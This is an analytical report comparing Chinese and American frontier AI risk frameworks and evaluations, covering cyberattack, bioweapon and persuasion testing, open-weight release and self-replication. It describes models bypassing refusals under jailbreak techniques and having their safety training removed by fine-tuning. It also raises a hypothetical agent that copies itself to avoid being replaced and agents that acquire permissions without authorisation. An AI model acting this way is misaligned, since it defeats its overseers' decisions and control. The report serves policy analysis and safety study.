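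By comparison, the 1.0 list is very mixed. It puts help with gambling and drug crime directly above help with nuclear weapons. It places recommendation systems that narrow what people read under the same heading as propaganda campaigns by hostile states. Unlawful content has its own entry, where TC260 mentions false information, discrimination and threats to "ideological security".

The American frameworks leave out ordinary crime and unlawful content. The companies restrict these uses through terms of service and content rules rather than capability thresholds. The table shows which of the more serious misuses each author includes.

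| Document | Cyberattack | Weapons | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework | Listed since 1.0, with its own heading in 3.0 | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile (1.0 and 2.0) | Listed as "cognitive warfare" (1.0) |
| Shanghai framework 2.0 | Red line | Separate red lines for biological and chemical risks | Red line |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Subject for study | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear thresholds | No threshold |
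| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High and Critical levels | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry | Removed in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Capability level | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear level | Capability level |
| Meta, version 2 | Catastrophic outcomes | Catastrophic outcomes for chemistry and biology | Not included |

A long list of risks suits a regulator, who has to deal with fraud and privacy as well as bioterrorism, but TC260 does not rank them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and expect control of politically sensitive content to remain the top priority in Chinese regulation, despite the new attention to weapons. A year later, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six major AI risks in the CAC's journal and put the threat to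 political, institutional and ideological security first, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has tried to set priorities more systematically. In November 2025 it proposed ranking risks by how severe they are, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that CAICT gives high priority to severe risks that current systems already pose. Catastrophic misuse that has never happened would tend to rank lower. Concordia AI was surprised that CAICT did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

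### Cyberattacks and weapons in the TC260 framework

Version 1.0 has two entries on cyberattacks. One lists techniques that AI makes easier or faster, such as cracking passwords, scanning networks and sending phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away access). The other covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit flaws across a wide range of targets. TC260 had already separated everyday hacking from something closer to OpenAI's High level, but it gave developers no test for telling which a model could do.

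TC260's technical measures fell short of the danger it described. For cyberspace risks, it proposed protecting AI systems from tampering and stopping them from leaking sensitive data. Neither measure hinders someone who uses a secure AI system to attack others. Its more general proposal to remove features that people might abuse comes closer to addressing that misuse.

In version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. OpenAI's later High threshold in biology and chemistry is based on much the same idea. The American frameworks do not cover missiles. A November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, also includes them, so grouping missiles with the other weapons is probably a habit of Chinese arms-control language. The two main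 safeguards TC260 proposed in version 1.0 were to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data and to trace what people ultimately use AI systems for.

In version 2.0, TC260 explained how terrorists might acquire this knowledge (quoted in English in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). Developers train models on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and some systems can also look up documents while they answer. Extremists could use both to learn how to make and use such weapons, which would weaken existing control regimes and increase the danger in every region. TC260 calls this a loss of control over "knowledge and capabilities". The phrase can mislead, because it refers to the spread of weapons expertise, not to an AI system escaping human control.

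Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably learn dual-use knowledge in training, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. They also count the misuse of AI for weapons among the significant changes in version 2.0. Version 1.0 had named the same weapons a year earlier, but in 2.0 TC260 added who would likely misuse AI and how it would help them.

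That explanation weakens the case for one of TC260's own remedies, excluding sensitive weapons data from training, which version 2.0 repeats from 1.0 in almost the same words. Filtering can remove specialist texts, but removing general chemistry and biology would make the model much less useful, and a system that can look things up may find what was filtered out. A developer who took that explanation seriously would also have to control what the model can retrieve and whom it answers.

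Other official documents have since covered the subject unevenly. A government white paper on arms control of 27 November 2025 called the risks involving both AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention AI. AI Safety in China suggests that the drafters may just have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on chemicals and AI that China had recently co-hosted. The regulator flagged biological risks from AI in September 2026, according to AI Safety in China (2026).

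Version 3.0 makes its clearest change on cyberattacks. They were one entry among five under cyberspace risks in 1.0, and now they have a heading of their own, which translates roughly as "risks of impact on network security". It stands at the same level as the headings for agents and for robots. TC260 places three entries under it:

- **The spread of attack capability.** Besides directing complex attacks in ordinary language, people could use AI to build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on. Attacks would become larger, more persistent and harder to notice.
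- **Defences that fall behind.** Conventional security products look for known patterns with fixed rules, and TC260 sees a risk of "structural" failure when attacks adapt automatically. Uneven progress in AI also upsets the balance of security capabilities.
- **Attacks that an agent starts by itself.** These are a problem of control more than of misuse, because nobody asked for the attack.

TC260's entry on defences has no close parallel in the American capability thresholds, which describe what a model adds for an attacker. The entry concerns the balance between attack and defence across a whole country or between countries. "Uneven progress" probably means that those with the best models can find and repair flaws in their own software before others can.

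Events in 2026 help explain why the subject gained its own heading. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Chen Yixin named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, although Martin notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that the best models' hacking ability has changed how Beijing sees the dangers of AI. The exact cause is uncertain, but the new heading fits a concern about national vulnerability better than one about criminals alone.

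### What Shanghai AI Lab found on cyberattacks

Shanghai AI Lab tests for two kinds of cyber danger, a distinction it takes from Google. One is uplift, in which the model makes a human attacker more capable. The other is "autonomy", in which the model carries out the attack itself, from exploring the target to reaching the final objective.

For uplift, the lab uses capture-the-flag challenges from CyBench, a public set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The model has to get into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests a particular skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a compiled program does. For autonomy, the lab asks whether a model can go from analysing a weakness to producing working attack code.

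The July 2025 tests found no model over the yellow line for cyber offence. The lab rated each experiment on a six-dot scale from green to red, and both cyber experiments got two dots. However, the lab observed that newly released models were gradually scoring worse on safety in this area. The result is also a little more reassuring than it should be, because the lab tested Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini but not the larger Claude Opus 4 and o3, which were already on sale.

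In a separate paper, the lab and two partner institutions tested seven frontier models on PACEbench, a benchmark for autonomous cyberattacks. Its designers thought existing tests were too easy and artificial, because a real attacker does not know in advance which machine has the flaw. PACEbench therefore includes networks of several machines, attacks that require a chain of steps, and working defences. The models managed some tasks with a single flaw but did much worse on the larger networks. None got past real defences such as web application firewalls, which filter the traffic reaching a website. According to AI Safety in China, the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks.

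The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* expanded PACEbench to 32 environments and replaced all the earlier models with thirteen others available by the end of January, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-4.7. Because the models and some of the tests changed together, comparing the two editions cannot show exactly how fast the danger grew. The new overview table no longer gives a risk zone for each experiment.

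On the capture-the-flag tasks, models with stronger general reasoning did better. The models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They also tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, and rarely recovered from errors. The lab described this as a significant limit on their reliability as autonomous attackers.

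Models overcame that limit before the end of the year. By December 2026, the two OpenAI models had beaten the British institute's hardest network, which required them to plan at length and recover from mistakes. The network had no active defenders, so the test does not show whether the models could also get past live defences like those that stopped the seven models on PACEbench. Still, the conclusions of July 2025 and February 2026 no longer describe the best models.

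*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduced Concordia AI's monitoring platform in 2025 and describes how it regularly tracks models from fifteen leading developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. AI Safety in China reported in August 2026 that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The Shanghai results mostly concern what models can do, while CAICT looked more closely at whether they refuse. It tested fifteen open-weight coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, both for faulty code and for misuse. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. Non-experts who asked for attack code in plain language got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused less than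 40% of the time when testers used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards, and resisted in 53.7% of cases when testers gave them existing code to rewrite for a malicious purpose.

CAICT's mostly medium ratings are consistent with the lab's green ones, because a model too weak to complete an attack on a network may still write a harmful script for anyone who asks. This compliance becomes more dangerous as models improve, and a developer who looked only at the green result in 2025 would have had little reason to fix it. AI Safety in China also reports CAICT's observation that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones give more weight to frontier risks and malicious intentions. CAICT's own coding tests are an exception to this pattern.

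The February report also describes a possible defence called RvB ("Red Team vs. Blue Team"), in which one side repeatedly attacks a system while the other repairs it. The lab found that these rounds raised the share of flaws that the models fixed. This partly answers TC260's worry about outdated defences, since the defender would no longer depend on fixed rules, but it helps only those who can run models about as good as the attacker's.

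### Biological and chemical tests

For biological and chemical risks, the July 2025 report has three experiments:

- Biological Protocol Diagnosis and Troubleshooting
- Biological Hazardous Knowledge and Reasoning
- Chemical Hazardous Knowledge and Reasoning

The lab gave the troubleshooting experiment two dots out of six, the same as the cyber experiments. It gave the biological knowledge experiment three, the same as persuasion, where it placed most models in the yellow zone. The difference helps explain why the lab concluded only that it could not rule out a yellow rating for most models.

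The two knowledge experiments measure what a model knows together with how readily it refuses to share it. A poor result could come from a knowledgeable model with average safeguards, or from a less knowledgeable one that rarely refuses. These cases call for different responses. Separate scores for knowledge and refusal would also better fit the framework's definition of capability.

American companies have faced the same uncertainty and acted on it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, a major 2026 industry safety report found that several frontier labs had recently added restrictions because they could not rule out their models helping novices develop chemical or biological weapons. Shanghai AI Lab was testing other developers' models, so it could only ask for more detailed threat modelling.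 It seems right to add safeguards while it is still uncertain whether a model could help a beginner make a weapon, because nobody should run the experiment that would settle the question.

The lab's updated edition of February 2026 covers cyber offence, persuasion and three risks connected with loss of control, but does not repeat the biological and chemical experiments. The Shanghai test reports' findings in those two areas therefore date from the summer of 2025. Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers both areas and is now the better Chinese source on recent models.

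Some Chinese scholars also consider the international rules weak. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, argues that AI can lower the technical barriers to bioterrorism, particularly if someone fine-tunes a model to remove its safety training. Xiao points out that no specialised treaty binds countries on this subject and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding way to verify compliance. If that is right, model-level safeguards matter more than they would under a stronger treaty.

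### Manipulation as a severe risk

Mass deaths from a pathogen clearly belong in a framework for severe risks. Manipulation is harder to place because it can mean anything from a pushy sales chatbot to a campaign that decides an election, and the frameworks have moved in opposite directions on it.

Shanghai AI Lab considers a model's persuasion successful when it significantly shifts the opinion of a person or another model through dialogue. The lab is especially concerned about influence that is hidden or unfair and works against the target's interests. For the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, it evaluated ten newly released models by having models try to persuade other models. It found recent reasoning models significantly more persuasive than earlier generations.

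The tests measure how far a model shifts its target's view, but not how it does so. A model that uses good evidence to talk someone out of a false belief about vaccines could score as high as one that invents evidence to talk them into it. Tests that use models as targets may also be a poor guide to how people would respond, because a chatbot may change its stated view simply because it was trained to be agreeable, whereas a person has memories, friends and other sources of information to fall back on. The tests are good evidence that models are becoming more persuasive in conversation, but weaker evidence that they can manipulate a population.

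The lab also reports a training method that cut the shift in opinion by up to 62.36% without reducing the models' general abilities. The lab says the method is meant to reduce models' "persuasion vulnerabilities", which suggests that it makes a model harder to sway. This could be valuable where agents negotiate with each other, but it would do little to protect a person whom a model is trying to persuade.

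The yellow rating that most models received for persuasion in July 2025 is also of limited use as a warning, because all eighteen models were already available and developers could not recall the thirteen with open weights. A developer could have learned more from crossing the line if the lab had set it at a level that only a few models reached.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework (2023) and removed it in April 2025. Under version 2, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or beyond remedy. It chose to address persuasion in other ways, such as guidelines for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. This decision is defensible because people have always tried to influence each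 other, opinions usually change slowly enough for others to respond, and the ability to persuade is hard to separate from the ability to teach or give good advice.

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that the company was expanding its risk domains and adding harmful manipulation to its misuse thresholds. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, when severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. A change of opinion alone is not enough, so the definition avoids the main flaw in the Shanghai measure. But someone has to estimate the harm, which is very difficult for something as diffuse as public opinion.

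Anthropic took a position between these two in its 2025 policy. It acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered the capability too poorly understood for a formal commitment. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines catastrophic outcomes for cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, but not for manipulation.

OpenAI's alternative, limiting use, works only if the company notices the misuse, and people who have been manipulated often don't know there is anything to report. Investigators can find networks of fake accounts more easily than a thousand private conversations that each moved one voter slightly. This difficulty is a good reason to test models for the ability to manipulate people before release, even if the results do not yet justify a fixed threshold.

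Politics complicates the matter further in China. Version 1.0 of TC260's framework put manipulation under "cognitive warfare", which includes fake news, extremist propaganda, interference in other countries' internal affairs, and social media bots that influence what the public discusses. The victim in these examples is often a state. Chen Yixin's article similarly warns of "hostile forces" that use AI to fabricate political rumours and stir up confrontation. The Shanghai definition concerns the interests of the person being persuaded, but it doesn't specify who decides what those interests are. A regulator could use the same red line against a foreign influence operation or against domestic criticism.

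As of December 2026, AI risk frameworks still differ on whether to include manipulation, and the differences do not divide neatly by country. Shanghai framework 2.0 has a red line for large-scale persuasion and manipulation, but *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* shows that Concordia AI, the framework's co-author, left manipulation out of the four domains its monitoring platform covered at launch. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation among the misuse levels, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The EU's Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, which has brought the subject back for companies that had dropped it or never included it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a heading for it, though the Preparedness Framework still leaves it out.

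## Open-weight release and the thresholds for misuse

Many safeguards in a typical AI risk framework operate after launch, on computers the developer controls. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot vet that copy's users, monitor its use or withdraw it.

Tse and colleagues point out that the developer also cannot trace harmful use to its source, and that nobody can enforce labels on AI-generated text or video, since users can run the model without adding them. People can also remove a model's safety training and republish the altered version for others who lack the skill to do so.

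Chinese developers often release even their strongest models with open weights, while Anthropic, for example, keeps its models closed. The Chinese government has generally supported open models, according to Sheehan and Singer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for tying openness to demonstrated safety, estimates that open models trail closed ones by only a few months. An American company may therefore first find a dangerous capability in a model whose use it can monitor, and the public may be able to download a model with a similar capability later the same year.

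Shanghai framework 2.0 is poorly suited to open-weight models. For yellow-zone models, which call for stronger safeguards, it relies on identity checks, filters on a hosted service's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers deploy the model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that all of these depend on control that developers give up when they release a model's weights. Without substitutes, much of what the framework prescribes for the yellow zone would be useless for the many leading Chinese models that are open-weight.

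### What a developer should assess

A developer can assess a closed model as customers will encounter it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues want the developer to assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced actor could make from the weights. They distinguish four groups of possible users:

- ordinary users, who rely on tools that others have published
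- skilled developers with a single powerful machine
- professional teams that can rework a model thoroughly
- well-resourced actors whose expertise, data and computing power rival the developer's own

An open release reaches all of these people, including some whom a closed service could try to keep out. The groups also help each other, because once a professional team has published an altered model, an ordinary user only has to download it.

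Standard tests put questions to the finished model, so they show only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. Tse and colleagues therefore think evaluators must modify the model as an attacker would, and test the result, before any open release. Auditors need full access to the weights for this. Before training begins, the developer should also estimate the "safety gap", which is the difference in dangerous capability between the model with and without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research that found this gap widens as models get larger.

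Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open models and apply them to the model's capability as released. They don't explain how to combine these thresholds with the worst-case test. A developer that lowered the threshold and also tested a modified model would partly count the same danger twice. This would err on the side of caution, which seems right because nobody can reverse an open-weight release.

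The largest models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, which limits who can misuse them. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This limit is weaker if such an actor shares its altered model through a service that others can use.

### Marginal risk and societal resilience

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and models. If a capability is already cheap and easy to get, another model with it adds little risk. Tse and colleagues use this idea to decide how much safety work a developer should do. A release that exceeds the best closed models calls for the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them calls for standardised evaluation and shared safety guidance, and one well below them calls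 only for simplified evaluation and self-governance.

The idea is sensible, but the closed frontier is a questionable baseline. A model that can write working attack software may get lighter treatment next year simply because closed models have improved. A closed model may also refuse a criminal's request, or its provider may ban the user, so criminals don't have full access to its capabilities. An open model that only matches it could therefore still add a great deal of risk.

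Small additions to risk also accumulate. If a developer tolerates an added risk of *ε* per release and each release adds 0.8*ε*, every release passes, but ten releases together add 8*ε*. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. To catch the problem, a review would have to measure from a fixed starting point and include other companies' releases, for which no single developer is responsible.

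However, open release can also increase societal resilience, the dimension that the companion adds to the Shanghai method. Defenders can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own systems, without sending sensitive data to a foreign provider or waiting for it to grant access. Open release therefore increases both the danger and the ability to cope with it. According to Tse and colleagues, the net effect depends on whether defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

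Countries differ in their resilience to misuse, so the threshold differs too, but weights published in Beijing are available almost everywhere the same day. Judging a release by the less prepared societies it reaches would be the cautious choice, and it would make the threshold much stricter.

### What each zone permits

| Zone | Release | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Full weights | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including from altered versions; the developer documents the model and follows its effects |
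| Yellow | Restricted or staged | The developer and hosting platforms apply safeguards; options include access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while evaluation of the weights continues |
| Red | Suspended or postponed | The developer re-evaluates the model; if it turns out to be red after release, others have to help limit the harm |

The green condition is stricter than it looks because people can remove safety training from an open-weight model, so the developer has to ask whether the model would be acceptable without it. Tse and colleagues warn that even tests of durable safeguards can make those safeguards look stronger than they are, so estimates of the remaining risk should carry wider uncertainty than for a closed model.

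They consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Studies they cite found that models trained on filtered data resist later tampering much better, without losing unrelated abilities. This strengthens the case for TC260's proposal to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, at least for open models. Filtering does not stop a model from looking information up, and it is less promising against cyberattacks, because finding software flaws relies heavily on ordinary programming knowledge.

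After release, whoever hosts the model has most of the remaining control over it. Tse and colleagues want distribution platforms and companies that deploy open models to take over identity checks and usage monitoring. Platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope are well placed to do this, but the use restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible if that version causes harm.

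### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI, which co-wrote the companion, had tried a staged release three months earlier. It unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed the weights by two weeks for safety evaluations, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to the model's greater skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI Wire's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model had identified more than 2,400 vulnerabilities.

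Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of choosing the right channel. In their account, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, broader access and a hosted service followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only when the evaluations and preparations were complete. They cite Z.AI's statement of 14 August, the day of the launch, which is better evidence of the plan than of how the release went. The Z.AI contributors would know what happened, but they had an interest in making their company's release look exemplary.

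Z.AI had also given paying subscribers access to its previous model, GLM-5.2, on 13 June, before releasing the weights, according to Dataconomy. A company can have commercial reasons for such a gap, so the delay alone is weak evidence of caution. The use of outside security partners is stronger evidence.

Under the companion's rules, yellow models can have a staged release and green models a full one. Tse and colleagues don't say which zone GLM-5.3 was in or, if it began as yellow, why it was moved to green. Two weeks of testing reduce the risk only if the developer is willing to change the model or withhold the weights after a bad result, or if defenders use the time to fix the flaws the model can find. Z.AI announced the length of the delay at launch, so it presumably expected to publish the weights.

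The marginal risk is also hard to judge. The AI Wire reported that GLM-5.3's exploitation scores were below those of closed models. Under the companion's approach, that counts towards lighter treatment. For someone the closed services would turn away, though, the better comparison is with other open models. GLM-5.3 roughly tied with Kimi K3, the leading open model, on a general index of intelligence, but that index doesn't show which was better at hacking.

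The most awkward fact for the companion is that the new skill came from further training of GLM-5.2's 700-billion-parameter base, not from a new base model. eWeek reports that Z.AI attributed all the improvement to this training. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so an actor with comparable data and computing power could in principle have made much the same improvement. Tse and colleagues tell developers to assess this kind of actor. By that standard, a worst-case cyber evaluation was due before GLM-5.2 was released, and delaying GLM-5.3 mainly protected against people who could not do the extra training themselves.

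### Why the companion leaves out loss of control

When Tse and colleagues list the risks of open release, they cover misuse and accidents but deliberately leave out loss of control. They give the reason in a single sentence, which one can set out as an argument:

1. The companion needs to cover only the risks that open release makes worse than closed release does.
2. A risk belongs on that list only if there is substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.
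3. There is no substantial evidence of this for loss of control.
4. The companion can therefore leave loss of control out until such evidence appears.

The first premise is a reasonable way to divide the work, since Shanghai framework 2.0 already covers loss of control. But a companion is also needed where open release leaves the danger unchanged but stops the usual response from working. If the response to a model that escapes control includes restricting access or withdrawing the release, it needs adapting for open weights, whether or not open release made the escape more likely.

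The second premise places the burden of proof on those who suspect a danger. Elsewhere Tse and colleagues reverse that burden, setting lower thresholds for open models and asking for wider margins of uncertainty because the developer cannot undo a mistake. They do not explain why loss of control should be an exception.

The third premise is the strongest. A model's tendency to resist correction comes mostly from its training, and publishing the weights does not change it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* similarly says that loss of control may occur with similar probability in any type of deployment, including internal use. The most capable models are also closed, and outside researchers can study an open model's internals for warning signs.

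However, the probability that a model starts to act outside human direction is only part of the risk. One can write the whole as

risk = *P*(start) × *P*(not stopped | start) × harm,

where the middle term is the probability that people fail to stop the model once it has started. Meta's judgment, and the companion's best case, concern mainly the first term. The fact that nobody can recall open weights bears on the second. The developer of a closed model can switch it off or repair it for every customer, whereas each operator of an open model has to notice the problem and act. Even if *P*(start) were identical, the overall risk could be higher for the open model.

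Removing safety training may also affect the first term. Tse and colleagues report that even well-intentioned customisation can weaken a model's safety training. If that training also taught the model to accept correction, the model may lose some of that willingness too. However, the evidence they cite is mainly about whether models still refuse harmful requests, and a model that answers any question does not necessarily resist being switched off. This evidence is a reason to test altered models for resistance to shutdown, but it does not show that they resist it.

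The omission is also inconsistent with other parts of the companion. Tse and colleagues say that open release widens every category of threat source, and they include a misaligned model as an example. They list the ability to game monitoring among the flaws that could spread from one open model to many products. They also adopt the Shanghai red line for loss of control, and a model that crosses it must not be released. A developer who follows the companion therefore has to decide whether a model has crossed this line, but the companion doesn't explain how open release might bring the model closer to it.

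Tse and colleagues are probably right that direct evidence is lacking, but their conclusion doesn't follow. Their own points about recall and altered models are reason enough to list loss of control as a risk to investigate. They promise to add it if evidence emerges, but developers are more likely to find such evidence if looking for it is part of the framework.

### TC260 on open models

TC260 addressed the risks from open weights in version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative discussion of them in China. The two main dangers it names are that defects in an open base model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models". The technical remedy is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from base models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it does address the spread of defects much better than it addresses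 criminal use.

In version 3.0, TC260 discusses open and closed models together, in an entry on unreliable safety mechanisms. It criticises closed models because the developer alone designs the safeguards, the rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. For open models, it warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. The companion bases its case for special treatment of open models on the same two weaknesses. In this entry, TC260 neither calls for special treatment nor sets a threshold for when a model is too dangerous to publish.

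Tse and colleagues also credit version 2.0 with a call for model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, inform users of the risks and specify prohibited uses, but they cite version 3.0 for it. The entry on safety mechanisms in 3.0 does not contain the call, and none of the headings in its chapter on governance measures mentions open models. Sheehan and Singer do not mention the call in their account of 2.0 either. The recommendation is therefore best cited as TC260's, without a version number. It relies on rules and warnings, which may guide honest users but will not stop someone who intends harm.

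### How OpenAI and Meta assess open releases

The two American companies here that have released open weights both test what an attacker could turn them into. In August 2025, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues. According to Tse and colleagues, the research involved tailoring open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and comparing them with other open and closed models. This combines the worst-case test with an estimate of marginal risk. The companion cites it as an example of both, so the Chinese approach to open models draws partly on OpenAI's work.

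Under Meta's framework, testers always try to get the best performance out of a model, but if Meta might release the weights, they also train the model further in the dangerous domain to estimate an upper limit on its capabilities. When Meta tests its safeguards for an open release, it assumes that adversaries can change the model's behaviour through further training. Meta also treats a move from closed deployment to open release as a reason to update the model's published risk report.

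For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the success rate stays below 75% in every category, the model's risk is "moderate or lower". Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it high for that type of deployment, holds the deployment back and moves on to harder tests. Breaking into a realistic company network of several machines without setting off standard alarms is one result that would confirm the high rating. The same model could pass as a hosted service and fail as an open release, because only the open version gets the extra training before the test. This procedure has much the same effect as the companion's lower threshold, in a form that others could check.

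Meta also uses a different baseline for marginal risk. It counts an outcome only if people could not bring it about using existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Tse and colleagues include existing AI models in their baseline, so a developer can defend a release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one. Meta's baseline for deciding which outcomes count does not allow this argument, and it does not rise as AI improves.

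Meta can still release a high-risk model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. For biological weapons, it gives the example of a model that responds safely to at least 80% of the questions in a test of hazardous requests, and to at least 40% when testers use typical attacks to bypass its refusals. These figures are useful for judging a hosted model, but the safeguards on an open model would also have to withstand an adversary who retrains it, and Tse and colleagues report that current methods seldom do. If Meta applies its own standard strictly, it can hardly publish the weights of a high-risk model at present.

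## Self-replication: what counts as it and how it is tested

An AI system replicates itself when it makes a working copy of itself, on the same machine or another one, without a person doing it. The copy has to run, so it needs the model's weights, the program that passes text to the model and carries out the model's actions, and a computer powerful enough to run both. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses a slightly stricter definition. The agent must deploy a complete, functional replica, including the model's weights, application code and software environment, on other machines or clusters (groups of linked servers) without human supervision.

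Self-replication is easy to confuse with copying files, spreading and surviving. A backup program that copies a model's weights to a second disk has only copied files, and there is still one system until somebody starts the other. A system spreads if its copies make further copies on new machines, as a computer worm does, but a system can replicate once and stop. Surviving without human support is harder still, because a copy on a rented server lasts only until somebody notices it or the bill goes unpaid. To last, it needs money, computing power and some way to avoid being switched off. American developers call the combination of replicating, spreading and surviving "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term from 2023 work by the group that became METR.

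If an engineer tells an agent to install a second copy of itself on a spare server and it does, that is self-replication, because the definition doesn't depend on who wanted the copy. But it shows only that the agent is capable of it. If the agent instead copies itself to that server after reading in an email that a newer model will replace it the next day, the steps may be exactly the same. But nobody asked for this copy, and it defeats a decision the engineer was entitled to make, so it is also a loss-of-control problem.

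The most difficult case is an agent that copies itself to meet a workload. Suppose an agent running a customer service starts two more copies of itself because the queue has grown too long. This counts as self-replication because no person started the copies. But cloud services have for years used simple rules to add copies of busy programs automatically, and nobody considers that dangerous. To judge the agent, one has to know whether it had permission to use the extra servers, whether it stopped at the number of copies it needed, and whether an engineer can find and remove them.

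An agent built on a hosted model such as Claude or GPT doesn't have the model's weights, so it can copy only the surrounding program. Each copy calls the same model over the internet, and the developer can stop them all at once by closing the account. Such a copy is not a complete replica under Shanghai AI Lab's own definition, but the lab counts it as one in its tests.

### From the Beijing statement to the Shanghai framework

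In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a set of red lines. The signatories included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.

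The word "able" makes this line very strict. An agent allowed to run programs on the server that stores its weights probably already has the ability, even if it never uses it. Read literally, the line would rule out many useful programming agents unless their developers blocked their access to the weights.

Shanghai AI Lab's paper on the AI-45° Law took up the Beijing red lines later in 2024, and the lab made self-replication one of the seven areas it tested under Shanghai framework 1.0. The July 2025 report sets a much higher threshold. An agent crosses the red line only if it copies itself without permission and in doing so seriously disrupts digital infrastructure over a wide area. The lab believes this can't be tested in a closed environment, so it wants large simulations of connected networks, with infrastructure engineers and security specialists making the final judgment. The ability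 to self-replicate, which was enough to cross the Beijing red line, now puts a model in the yellow zone at most.

Shanghai framework 2.0 places self-replication under its red line for loss of control.

Version 1.0 of TC260's framework lists self-replication in an entry on AI becoming uncontrollable in the future, together with acquiring external resources, becoming self-aware and seeking power. Version 2.0 keeps it in the corresponding entry. Neither version defines the term, so a developer could not tell from the text whether adding copies of a system to meet a workload would count.

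In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 lists among the flaws of current models that they may acquire system permissions and external resources without authorisation to finish a task. It previously treated this behaviour as a future risk. The entry doesn't mention copying, but an agent would need unauthorised access to other machines to replicate beyond its operator's reach. TC260 classifies escape from human control separately, among the risks AI poses to society as a whole.

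### The Fudan study and the objections to it

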